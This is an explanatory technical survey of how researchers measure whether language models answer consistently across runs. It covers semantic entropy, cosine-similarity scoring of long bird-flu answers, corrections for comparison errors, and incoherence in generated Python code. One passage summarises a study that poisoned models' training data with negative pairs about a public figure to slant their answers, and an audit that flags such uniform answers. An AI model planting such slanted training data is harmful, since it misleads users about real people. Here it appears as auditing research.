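Normalised mutual information is 1 if two groupings are identical and 0 if knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. It is useful here because agreement on pairs can make a crude method look good. The embedding method with the wide radius agreed with the person on two pairs out of three, but its groups bore little relation to the person's.

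These figures also limit the error in an estimate of D. D is the share of pairs that fall in different groups, so a method that agrees with the person on 85% of pairs gives an average D within 0.15 of the person's. The error is smaller if false matches and false separations partly cancel out. But 0.15 is nearly as large as the D of 0.18 in the France example, so a small D from automatic groups is worth checking by hand. Only one person sorted the replies, so the study doesn't measure how closely two people would have agreed.

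### Other ways to group the answers

Several recent studies have tried to improve on entailment. Hoche and colleagues kept the entropy formula but replaced the entailment judge with an embedding model they trained to recognize matching answers. For training data, they sampled repeated answers from one language model and had another model mark each answer right or wrong. They treated two right answers to the same question as a match, and a right answer paired with a wrong one as a non-match. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, using the embedding model raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726.

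Part of that gain may come from a weak baseline. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy with the usual entailment judge scored only 0.577 in their tests. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.79 for it on the same dataset with two other models. Entailment judges do have known weaknesses, such as putting equivalent answers of different lengths in separate groups, and these could lower scores more for some models than for others.

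Raveendran and colleagues also replaced entailment with embeddings. Their method had the best or tied-best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, though often by a small margin (for example, 0.801 against 0.784 for LLaMA-2-7B on TriviaQA). The researchers tuned two settings for each combination using answers already marked right or wrong.

However, their method would be a poor choice for measuring repeatability. As they describe it, the program always splits the answers into at least two groups unless the embeddings are practically identical. Ten correct answers in different words would therefore land in at least two groups, which would make a perfectly consistent model look inconsistent. This splitting need not hurt the AUROC much, since that depends only on whether wrong answers score higher than right ones.

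In tests on medical images, Gautam and colleagues found that embeddings often separated right from wrong answers better than entailment did, but entailment did better for one of the three models and for full-sentence answers.

For some tasks, no model of meaning is necessary. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, ran four models from OpenAI and Anthropic five times on each of 130 prompts. The prompts were school maths problems, multiple-choice questions and instructions with a checkable rule, such as writing a sentence without digits. A program extracted the final number or letter, or checked whether the reply obeyed the rule, and they computed the entropy of the results. This simple score performed about as well as semantic entropy:

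| Model | Entropy of extracted answers (AUROC) | Semantic entropy (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.793 | 0.766 |
| GPT-4o | 0.643 | 0.609 |

The comparison is less informative than it looks, because Arana and colleagues' version of semantic entropy grouped answers by exact match instead of entailment. It first converted the answers to a standard form, so that 26 and 26.00 counted as equal. Arana and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the two scores functionally equivalent on such tasks. The result supports using a plain string comparison when a program can extract the answer, but it provides little evidence about free-text answers, where "Paris" and "the French capital, Paris" have to match.

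McCabe and colleagues changed the summary score instead of the comparison rule. They estimated how many meanings a model could produce for a question, including ones that had not yet appeared, because entropy estimated from ten runs tends to be too low. Of eleven methods for detecting wrong answers, two estimates of this count ranked among the top four, while standard semantic entropy ranked seventh or lower. This count is even more sensitive to rare answers than entropy is, so although it may detect errors well, it is a worse guide to whether two runs will agree.

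### Why low entropy does not show that an answer is right

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not address errors that a model has learned from its training data and repeats consistently. Their average AUROC of 0.790 means that when a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher entropy about a fifth of the time.

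Training can easily produce answers that are consistent but slanted. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) trained four models on 100 negative question-and-answer pairs about one public figure, mixed with 100 pairs on other subjects. Afterwards, 73% to 88% of each model's answers about that person were negative.

Their auditing method treats low entropy as a possible warning sign, flagging a model for human review when its answers are unusually uniform and differ from those of most other models. Liao and colleagues took a similar approach to models that interpret images. Human reviewers confirmed 137 of the 142 flagged cases, and 96% of the flagged cases had an entropy of exactly zero. One model consistently linked facial symmetry and skin tone in photographs to personal qualities. Such audits can miss errors that all the models share, because they only flag a model that differs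 from the rest.

High entropy does not show that an answer is wrong, either. A model asked to name a continent could name a different one on each of seven runs and be right every time.

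## Long answers on avian influenza scored by similarity, and tests of the comparison rules

A chatbot asked whether cooked poultry is safe during a bird flu outbreak may answer in several hundred words. Two answers of that length rarely entail each other in full, because each is likely to include some detail the other leaves out. Researchers who study long answers therefore often score how similar two answers are instead of sorting them into groups. Dalla Pria and colleagues did this for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, using questions about H5N1 avian influenza.

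### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding model, or encoder, turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector. Its training gives texts with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

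### The bird flu study

Dalla Pria and colleagues took 15 questions from Reddit discussions, such as whether the virus can reach an infant through breastfeeding and whether reported cases had fallen only because of reduced testing. Each model answered each question 30 times at temperature 1, the default for both. The researchers then reworded every question in five ways, for example by asking the model to think step by step or to start from a prior belief and update it. Each model answered each rewording 30 times, bringing the total to 5,400 answers.

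They calculated two scores for each question, adapting a method from Shyr and colleagues' *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (2025):

- **Semantic repeatability:** take the cosine similarity of every pair among the 30 answers to the original question (435 pairs) and average them.
- **Semantic reproducibility:** average the 30 vectors for each rewording into one vector, called a centroid. Then take the cosine similarity of every pair among the five centroids (10 pairs) and average them.

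Both scores then go through the formula (S + 1) / 2, which moves them from a scale of −1 to 1 onto a scale of 0 to 1. The averages over the 15 questions were:

| Model | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.962 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.968 | 0.966 |

The rescaling makes the numbers look higher. Two texts with a cosine of zero would score 0.5, and GPT-5's 0.932 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.864. Its lowest score, on the question about reduced testing, was 0.87, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.74.

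Dalla Pria and colleagues conclude that a user who repeats a question is likely to get the same central meaning each time. That may be true, but the similarity scores are weak evidence for it. All 30 answers to a question are about the same subject, so they would score as fairly similar even if some disagreed. The study has no set of contradictory answers for comparison, so we don't know how far disagreement would lower the score.

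The main encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, also reads only the first 384 tokens of a text by default. Gemini's answers to the original questions averaged 827 tokens. The researchers shortened the texts by removing common words such as "the", but do not mention splitting them, so the scores may not reflect the ends of many answers.

To test how much the choice of encoder matters, they repeated the analysis with three others. They report an intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variation in the four encoders' average score that comes from differences between questions. For repeatability, it was 0.94 for GPT-5 and 0.71 for Gemini. For a single encoder, the same formula gives about 0.80 and 0.38. The ranking of questions by how consistently Gemini answered them therefore depends heavily on the encoder.

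### Why rewording seemed to make GPT-5 more consistent

GPT-5 scored higher for reproducibility than for repeatability on 13 of the 15 questions. This is probably because averaging 30 vectors into a centroid cancels most of the variation between runs before the comparison, not because its answers varied less when the wording changed than when it stayed the same.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose every vector has length 1, two answers to the same wording have an average cosine of s, and two answers to different wordings have an average cosine of t. The squared length of a centroid is then 1/30 + (29/30)s, and the cosine between two centroids is about t divided by this squared length. For GPT-5, s is 0.864, so the squared length is about 0.869. If rewording had no effect, t would equal s, and the reproducibility score would be about 0.997 after rescaling.

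GPT-5's actual score of 0.962 is well below that. Working backwards from 0.962 gives a t of about 0.80, or 0.90 after rescaling, which is lower than the repeatability score of 0.932. The same calculation for Gemini gives 0.94, also lower than its repeatability score of 0.968. Rewording therefore probably made both models less consistent. Both estimates assume that answers to a reworded question vary among themselves about as much as answers to the original.

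Dalla Pria and colleagues acknowledge that using centroids may raise their reproducibility scores, and they warn against comparing those scores with ones from pairwise methods. Their own comparison of reproducibility with repeatability has the same problem, because they calculated repeatability from pairs.

### Scores from other studies

Other studies report similarity on different scales. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* ran DeepSeek eight times on 44 questions about one scientific paper and reported an average cosine of 0.664 over the 28 pairs of runs, without rescaling. In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Lee and Park (2026) had models answer questions in Korean about student life, each question ten times. They averaged the cosine between each answer and the centroid of all ten, which gives a higher number than comparing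 the answers in pairs. The last column of the table gives all of these scores converted to the average cosine between two answers.

| Model and task | Reported score | Average cosine between two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, bird flu | 0.968 | 0.936 |
| GPT-5, bird flu | 0.932 | 0.864 |
| Typical model, Korean scenarios | about 0.95 | about 0.89 |
| DeepSeek, questions about a paper | 0.664 | 0.664 |

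Even the last column can't be used to rank the models, because the encoders, questions and answer lengths all differ. For example, DeepSeek's answers were limited to 100 words, so changing a few words could affect their similarity scores more.

Comparisons within one study are safer. DeepSeek's average cosine similarity was 0.921 on the one question with a single checkable fact (the paper's publication reference), 0.750 on questions that asked for a description, and 0.551 on questions that asked for an explanation. These scores can't distinguish a different explanation from the same explanation in different words, so they don't show that a model's explanations vary more in substance than its descriptions, although that is plausible. The researchers treat cosine similarity as only a coarse indicator of shared topic. When they compared DeepSeek with a person, both replied that one question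 did not apply, but the difference in wording lowered their similarity.

The encoder also has to suit the language. Lee and Park tested whether models answer more consistently when the prompt makes them separate facts, assumptions and emotions. They found that models did when similarity was measured with a multilingual encoder, but with MiniLM, which is optimised for English, the effect was only 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.844). MiniLM gave the Korean answers cosine similarities so close to 1 that there was little room for a difference to show.

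Formatting can have the opposite effect and create a false difference in similarity scores. When Lee and Park told models to reply in JSON (a data format with labelled fields), the answers appeared much more similar. The gain disappeared once they removed the labels, which were the same in every answer.

A model can also choose a different action while giving similar supporting text. In another of their tests, 16 models each saw one of their own earlier answers and then answered again. The facts and assumptions each model listed had an average cosine similarity of 0.992 with those in its earlier answer, but the models changed their chosen action 33% of the time. These were not fresh runs, because the earlier answer was part of the input, but comparing only the supporting text would still have missed the changes.

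Two measures can disagree about which model is more consistent. Caraus, Buscemi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for Technical Telecom Question Answering*, asked two models 105 questions, repeating each question 20 times. DeepSeek R1 scored as more consistent when they compared words and phrases, and Gemma 3 did when they compared embeddings. They calculated how similar each answer was to the next, but reported how much that similarity varied rather than how high it was, so a model whose answers were always equally unlike each other would have scored as perfectly consistent.

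### Testing the rules on pairs with a known relation

Hoche and colleagues tested comparison rules on pairs of short factual answers that they built to either match or conflict. In one test, they had a language model replace the key fact in a correct sentence, for example changing the author of *The Origin of Species* from Charles Darwin to Alfred Wallace. In another, they paired the shortest correct answer to a question with the longest. Each test used 1,000 pairs, except the one on shared endings, which used 491. The table gives the average similarity on each test, including the scores of an encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained.

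| Pair of answers | Should they match? | Existing rule | Average score | New encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, key fact changed | No | General encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Right and wrong answers with the same last four words | No | Language model's internal vectors | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Shortest and longest correct answers | Yes | Entailment | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Correct sentence and bare name | Yes | Entailment | 0.27 | 0.57 |
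| Correct sentence and bare name | Yes | General encoder | 0.36 | 0.57 |

The general encoder gave contradictory pairs a much higher average score (0.91) than equivalent pairs that differed in form (0.36). No cutoff can fix this, because one low enough to match "Paris" with "The capital of France is Paris" would also match most of the contradictions.

This is a serious problem for the bird flu scores. Suppose 29 answers say that cooked poultry is safe and one says that it isn't. The odd answer is in 29 of the 435 pairs, so non-replicability (D) is 0.067. If agreeing pairs have a cosine of 0.94 and conflicting pairs 0.91, the average cosine falls only from 0.940 to 0.938. Dalla Pria and colleagues used different encoders from the one in this test, so the exact figures don't carry over. But changing one fact alters a smaller share of a long answer than of a single sentence.

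The entailment model made the opposite mistake and separated answers that agree. Hoche and colleagues attribute this to longer answers containing details that shorter ones don't entail. This can't be the whole explanation, because their score averages the entailment probability in both directions. If the model had reliably assigned a high probability to the long answer entailing the short one, the average would have been at least about 0.5. The average was 0.29, so the model must often have assigned a low probability in that direction too.

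In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) found a similar pattern in longer answers. They told models to reply in a clipped style and used two-way entailment to compare each reply with the same model's normal answer. Across six models, 51.9% of all clipped replies were correct but failed the entailment test. The figure rose to 80.4% when they adjusted for length, so length alone doesn't explain the failures. Some of these pairs are real disagreements, in which the normal answer was wrong. In others the reasoning may have differed, which matters only to a reader who wants the reasoning.

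### Training an encoder to compare answers

Hoche and colleagues trained their encoder on the answers described earlier, each marked right or wrong. Training penalises the encoder unless two right answers to a question are at least 0.2 more similar to each other than one of them is to a wrong answer. The encoder reads the question along with each answer, so it can learn which part of an answer matters.

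One of the researchers' methods for training the encoder worked best when it used wrong answers to the same question. Its AUROC, which is higher the better a score separates wrong answers from right ones, was then 0.759. With answers to unrelated questions it was 0.705, probably because the encoder could tell those apart by topic. Without any answers to push apart, it fell to 0.650, below the untrained encoder's 0.679.

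The researchers put the new encoder into seven existing methods for detecting wrong answers, including semantic entropy. They tested each method on 18 combinations of model and dataset, and the encoder improved the AUROC in 120 of the 126 cases. The best average AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.76, so the score puts a right and a wrong answer in the wrong order about 24% of the time instead of 32%. The encoder took about 0.03 seconds per question to compare 20 answers, while the entailment model took more than a second.

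The similarity cutoff that is best for catching errors, as measured by AUROC, may exaggerate how often a model changes its answer. To sort answers into groups, Hoche and colleagues counted two answers as the same if their similarity was above 0.5. Raising that cutoff to 0.7 improved the AUROC of one method from 0.724 to 0.751. But the average similarity between correct sentences and bare names was only 0.57, so the higher cutoff would probably separate many pairs that give the same answer.

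### How comparison errors change D

With any yes-or-no comparison rule, two error rates determine how far the measured D is from the true one:

- The false-split rate a is the share of equivalent pairs that the rule marks as different.
- The false-merge rate b is the share of different pairs that the rule marks as equivalent.

A fraction D of all pairs really differ, and the rule catches a share 1 − b of them. The other 1 − D are equivalent, and the rule wrongly separates a share a of those. The measured value is therefore

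observed D = D(1 − b) + (1 − D)a

Suppose the true D is 0.05 and both error rates are 0.1. The measured value is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14, almost three times the true one. About two-thirds of the pairs that the rule marks as different are actually equivalent. With the same error rates, other values of D change as follows:

| True D | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
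| Measured D | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

A perfectly repeatable model scores 0.10, the false-split rate. The errors also multiply the difference between any two models' scores by 1 − a − b, here 0.8. For a model that rarely changes its answer, false splits cause most of the error in the score, because nearly all the pairs are equivalent.

### Correcting for the errors

Solving the equation for D gives

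D = (observed D − a) / (1 − a − b)

In the example, (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.8 = 0.05, which is the true value. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that grade answers. The evaluator first needs a calibration set of examples labelled by people to estimate the two error rates.

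*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to pairs. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different reviewers of the same paper were similar, and checked it on 164 labelled pairs. It correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its false-split rate was 12.9% and its false-merge rate was 3.2%. If a comparison rule with those error rates marked 20% of a model's answer pairs as different, the corrected D would be (0.20 − 0.129) / 0.839, or about 0.08.

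The correction assumes that the calibration examples are independent of the test data (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, 2026) and that 1 − a − b is not zero. If it is zero, the rule marks equivalent and different pairs as different equally often, so its output contains no information about D. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that when 1 − a − b is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the estimates.

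The error rates must also be the same in the calibration set as in the data the evaluator wants to correct. This is doubtful when one calibration set is used for several models. Tests by Hoche and colleagues suggest that an entailment model would make more false splits for a model whose answers vary in length than for one that always replies with a single word. Labelling pairs from each model separately is safer.

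Small calibration sets leave a lot of uncertainty in the corrected D. If the rule splits 10 of 100 pairs that an evaluator has labeled equivalent, the 95% confidence interval for the false-split rate runs from about 5% to 18%. With a measured D of 0.14 and a false-merge rate of 0.1, the corrected D could be as high as 0.11 or could be negative, in which case evaluators normally replace it with zero.

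A corrected value of zero doesn't prove that a model is repeatable, either. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that found no defects in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction can't turn a measured rate of zero into a positive one. Similarly, a comparison rule that matched every pair of answers would give a measured D of zero for any model. No correction is possible for such a rule, because its false-split rate is 0 and its false-merge rate is 1, so 1 − a − b is zero.

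If the model seems fairly repeatable, an evaluator with limited time for labelling should usually concentrate on equivalent pairs. In the example with a measured D of 0.14, using 0.05 instead of 0.10 for the false-split rate changes the corrected D from 0.05 to 0.11. The same mistake in the false-merge rate changes it by only 0.003.

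## Programs compared by running them

Comparing two texts requires judging what they say, and errors in that judgement distort D. An evaluator can observe a program's function directly by running it, because that function is the output the program returns for each input. Two programs that share no variable names and use different algorithms are still interchangeable for anyone who needs only their outputs, if they return the same output for every input.

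Early work on ChatGPT found that repeated requests often produced programs that behaved differently. *Measuring LLM Code Generation Stability via Structural Entropy* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Ouyang and colleagues in which, for 75.8% of tasks, no test output was the same across the runs. The models behind ChatGPT have changed several times since that study.

### Equivalence on every input is undecidable

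No algorithm can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they return the same outputs on all inputs. For any program P, we can write one program that ignores its input and returns 0, and another that runs P and then returns 0. These two are equivalent exactly when P stops, so an algorithm that could check any pair for equivalence could also determine whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. People can still prove that particular pairs of programs are equivalent.

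Most studies therefore run the programs on a sample of inputs. If two programs differ on a share δ of inputs, a test on m random inputs misses the difference with probability (1 − δ)ᵐ. With 1,000 inputs, this probability is about 0.00004 for a difference that affects 1 input in 100, but 0.90 for one that affects 1 in 10,000.

Running programs on a fixed list of inputs has two advantages over the rules for comparing text. First, matching is transitive, because programs match only if their whole lists of outputs are identical, so the answer groups don't depend on the order of comparison. Second, if the programs involve no randomness, any difference in output is a real difference in function. The only possible errors are then false merges, which can make the measured D too low but not too high.

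### Two programs that differ on the empty list

Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the average of a list of numbers, and it writes one of two programs. Both divide the sum of the list by its length, but program A returns 0 if the list is empty.

| Input | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 4, 9] | 5 | 5 |
| [7] | 7 | 7 |
| [ ] | 0 | division-by-zero error |

If the model writes A 60% of the time and B 40%, two runs produce different functions with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. This is D when the evaluator groups programs by their behaviour on all inputs. If only 1 input in 100 is an empty list, their programs return different outputs on a random input with probability 0.48 × 0.01 = 0.0048. If the test inputs never include an empty list, both measured values are zero.

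### Incoherence and error

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, call the 0.0048 in this example the pointwise incoherence. They wanted to find out how often a model's programs are wrong without needing a correct program to compare them with. The revised version is Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*.

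Write Π₁ and Π₂ for the programs from two independent runs, X for a random input, and f* for the function that returns the correct output. The error E and the incoherence I are

E = P(Π₁(X) ≠ f*(X))

I = P(Π₁(X) ≠ Π₂(X))

Incoherence (I) is the average of D over the inputs, where D is calculated for each input by grouping the model's possible programs according to the output they return.

The main theorem is that I is at most 2E. The proof has three steps:

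1. If two programs return different outputs on an input, at least one of them is wrong on it, because the correct output can't equal both.
2. The probability that the two programs differ is therefore at most the probability that at least one is wrong.
3. That probability is at most the sum of the two programs' separate error probabilities, E + E.

The error is therefore at least half the incoherence. Suppose a model's program is right with probability 0.9 on every input and otherwise returns one particular wrong output. Then the incoherence I is 0.18, so the error E must be at least 0.09, and its true value is 0.1.

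The bound is looser when incoherence is high. If no two programs ever agreed, I would be 1 and the theorem would give an error of at least 0.5. The true error would be 1, because if the model had any chance of returning the correct output, two runs would sometimes both return it. Two programs are both right, and so agree, with probability at least (1 − E)², which gives the tighter bound E ≥ 1 − √(1 − I).

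Incoherence puts no upper limit on the error, because a model can write the same wrong program every time.

### Tests on 16 models

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP (426 tasks) and HumanEval (164). Each model wrote ten programs per task at a temperature of 0.6. The researchers generated 1,000 inputs per task by randomly changing the benchmark's own test inputs (fuzzing), for example by adding 1 to a number or deleting an item from a list. The reference program supplied with each task defined the correct outputs.

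Averaged over the models, incoherence was above zero on 69% of the MBPP tasks where a model's programs made any errors, and on 66% of such HumanEval tasks. The average error was lower on tasks with zero incoherence, at 19% instead of 30% on MBPP and 5% instead of 11% on HumanEval.

The value of this signal varies greatly between models. The table gives some of the HumanEval results.

| Model | Average error, all tasks | Average error, tasks with zero incoherence | Tasks with errors that incoherence detected |
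|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 2.6% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 4.6% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-Coder R1 | 7.2% | 1.8% | 75% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 6.0% | 30% |

When ten programs from Llama 3.1 8B all agreed, they were much more likely than usual to be right. For Claude 4 Opus, agreement was almost no evidence of correctness, because it repeated most of its errors. Higher accuracy alone doesn't explain this, since DeepSeek-Coder R1 had a similar error rate to Claude 4 Opus and its errors were much easier to detect.

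The researchers also ranked the 16 models by the share of tasks with any incoherence and by the share with any error. The rank correlation between the two lists (1 means an identical order) was 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. They conclude that incoherence can reliably replace comparison with correct programs when evaluating models, but that seems too strong for models of similar ability. On MBPP, Llama 4 Maverick had a lower average incoherence than DeepSeek-Coder R1 (6.8% against 8.1%) but a higher average error (29.8% against 22.9%).

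More programs per task reveal more errors. These are the shares of GPT-4o's tasks with errors that incoherence detected:

| Programs per task | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 40% | 64% | 72% | 77% | 81% |
| HumanEval | 33% | 58% | 70% | 83% | 82% |

Valentin and colleagues report that using 50 programs instead of 10 gained eight percentage points, but their detailed figures show almost nine on MBPP and eleven on HumanEval. The change raised the cost of the MBPP test from about $9 to $44. Using 10,000 inputs instead of 100 had a smaller effect, raising the MBPP figure from 68% to 74%.

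Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased error detection on MBPP from 54% to 81% at almost no extra cost. But it also changes how often the model writes each program, so incoherence measured at a temperature of 1 doesn't show how repeatable the model is at 0.2.

### How many comparisons an evaluator needs

Suppose an evaluator compares two new programs on a new random input, repeats this N times, and never sees a disagreement. If the incoherence were 5% or more, the chance of this would be at most 0.95ᴺ. At N = 59, that is 4.85%. So 59 independent comparisons without a disagreement give an upper confidence bound of 5% on I, at 95% confidence. For a bound of ε at confidence 1 − δ, the number of comparisons is

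N = ln δ / ln(1 − ε), rounded up

Estimating how large the incoherence is takes many more comparisons. To get within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to use

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), rounded up

The formula gives 738 comparisons for an estimate within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. Halving the margin of error roughly quadruples that number. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the worst case, so fewer comparisons are often enough when I is close to zero.

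### Why pairs drawn from ten programs are not independent

Each of these comparisons requires two new programs, so 59 comparisons take 118 programs and 738 take 1,476. To save money, Valentin and colleagues generated only ten programs per task in their main experiment. For each of the 1,000 inputs, they picked two of the ten at random and compared their outputs. They acknowledge that this adds some variance, but it can add a lot.

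Suppose a model writes its usual program 95% of the time, and otherwise writes one whose output differs from the usual program's on every input. The incoherence, which is the chance that two sampled programs disagree on an input, is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. With 59 independent comparisons, the chance of seeing no disagreement would be about 0.3%. But if the model writes ten programs, there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that all ten are the usual one, in which case all 1,000 comparisons agree. Testing those ten programs on more inputs wouldn't reveal any disagreement, because the unusual program isn't among them.

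Counting pairs instead of inputs doesn't solve the problem, because the pairs aren't all independent. Ten programs form 45 pairs, but if program 1 matches program 2 on an input, and program 2 matches program 3, then programs 1 and 3 must also match, so comparing them adds no information. At most five pairs can be formed without using a program twice. If those five independent comparisons show no disagreement, the upper bound on the incoherence is still about 45%.

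The random picks also pair a program with itself one time in ten, which makes the estimate 10% too low on average. Evaluators can avoid this by always picking two different programs.

### When more than one behaviour is correct

Valentin and colleagues say that detecting errors by incoherence never produces false positives, because incoherence (I) can only be above zero if error (E) is. This assumes that each input has exactly one correct output. That assumption can fail when the task is to average a list, because the description doesn't mention empty lists and so allows three definitions of a correct program. Suppose the model writes program A 60% of the time and program B 40% of the time, the two differ only on empty lists, and 1 in 100 inputs is an empty list. I is then 0.0048 under all three definitions.

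| Correct behaviour on an empty list | E | 2E | Is I at most 2E? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return 0 | 0.004 | 0.008 | Yes |
| Raise an error | 0.006 | 0.012 | Yes |
| Either | 0 | 0 | No |

If either behaviour is acceptable, the first step of the proof fails. The programs then return different outputs although neither is wrong, so the incoherence is a false positive.

The experiment could not have revealed this problem, because it judged correctness by the reference program. A program that differed from the reference on a point the description left open would have counted as wrong. Fuzzing probably makes such cases more common, because it can create inputs the description's author never considered.

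In *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) found that among 219 tasks from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, at least seven accept several outputs, such as items in any order. There may be more, because they only inspected tasks where the most common behaviour had been marked wrong.

If the order of the items doesn't matter, an evaluator can sort the outputs before comparing them. In *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson advise benchmark designers to make the description more precise or to avoid testing points that are open to interpretation. One of their questions asks for the sum of the even numbers in part of a list and specifies that the function should return 0 if there are none.

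For measuring repeatability, the disagreement between A and B is a true positive. Someone who asks for the program again and gets B instead of A may find that a report that used to show 0 now crashes. The disagreement is a false positive only if it is taken as evidence that one of the programs is wrong.

### When every program makes the same wrong choice

Programs from repeated runs may still agree when the task description is unclear. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) gives the example of an MBPP task that asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal, but the benchmark's tests expected the largest whole number.

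On some tasks, a model's ten programs all behaved the same way and were all wrong. For the three models tested, these made up more than 3% of tasks on HumanEval, 10% to 16% on MBPP and 18% to 32% on LiveCodeBench. Other researchers had made versions of the MBPP tasks with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. On these, incoherence rose on average, but so did the share of tasks on which all ten programs were wrong in the same way, to between 23% and 55%.

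"Wrong" here means different from what the original description specified. A program can be a reasonable interpretation of a deliberately ambiguous description and still fail the tests, so these percentages overstate how badly the models program. But they show that agreement between runs is weak evidence that a description is clear.

Some tools ask the user a question only when the generated programs disagree, so they ask nothing when the programs agree on a wrong behaviour. Richter and Papadakis simulated such a tool with GPT-4.1-mini, and a language model that knew the intended program played the user. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the questions raised the share of correct programs from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% for the original descriptions. The tool keeps asking until all the programs agree, so on the other 48.7% of tasks they had agreed on a wrong behaviour. These include the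 23% of tasks where the tool returned a wrong program without asking anything.

More runs would catch some of these cases. If about 300 programs all behave the same way, the chance that the next one behaves differently is below 1%, at 95% confidence. But running Claude Sonnet 4.5 that many times on each of 378 MBPP tasks would cost about $391, compared with $13 for ten runs. A model that always makes the same wrong choice would also pass this test.

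### Functional clustering

Ravuri and Amarasinghe use agreement between programs to decide whether to return one at all. Their method, functional clustering, works as follows:

1. A language model writes many programs for the task.
2. A language model also writes test inputs, without the expected outputs.
3. The evaluator runs every program on every input and groups the programs whose outputs are all identical.
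4. If the largest group contains at least a chosen share τ of the programs, the evaluator returns any program from it. Otherwise, the evaluator abstains.

The reasoning behind comparing programs by running them is that correct programs should all behave alike, while random mistakes should produce many different behaviours. The method is similar to semantic entropy, but it runs the programs instead of judging their meaning.

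On LiveCodeBench, the researchers generated 100 programs per task, and about 35% of the programs were correct. The method returned a program for 36.8% of tasks at one threshold, with a 2% error rate, and for 15.6% of tasks at a stricter threshold, with no errors.

These error rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same tasks they report results for. The zero-error result also comes from only 33 programs (15.6% of 212 tasks). Even if the researchers had fixed the threshold in advance, 33 correct programs out of 33 would be compatible with an error rate of almost 9% at 95% confidence.

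Half of the 100 programs came from GPT-4o and half from Claude 3 Haiku. No wrong program was in a group with more than 57% of the programs, but a group that large must include programs from both models. At that level, the method tests both whether the two models agree and whether each one repeats itself. Ravuri and Amarasinghe note that using different models helps because they are less likely to misread a task in the same way.

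The researchers also give a formula for the chance that a behaviour seems more common than it is. If a behaviour has a true share C below the threshold τ, the chance that it reaches the threshold in n independent runs is at most

exp(−n × [τ ln(τ/C) + (1 − τ) ln((1 − τ)/(1 − C))])

They give this probability as about one in a million for 100 runs and a true share 0.2 below the threshold. That is correct for a threshold of 0.95, but for 0.6 the probability is about 3 in 10,000. Either is small enough for most purposes. However, the formula doesn't protect against a wrong behaviour that is actually common.

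On HumanEval, the researchers used only GPT-4o's programs. Four tasks passed the threshold even though their programs were wrong, and in each case the programs were based on a misreading of the description. One of these tasks was to sort whole numbers by the sum of their digits. The description didn't explain how to add the digits of a negative number, although its example implied that −12 gives −1 + 2 = 1. After the researchers added a sentence explaining this, most of the programs were correct.

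Passing the threshold doesn't mean a model is repeatable. If the largest group holds 57% of the probability, D is at least 0.49, so two runs have about an even chance or more of behaving differently. The method can pick out a program that is probably right even when the model often writes programs that behave differently.

### Comparing code without running it

Some code is hard or unsafe to run, for example because it needs a database or could damage the system. An evaluator can instead have a language model judge whether two programs are equivalent, but the model can mistake equivalent programs for different ones and different programs for equivalent ones.

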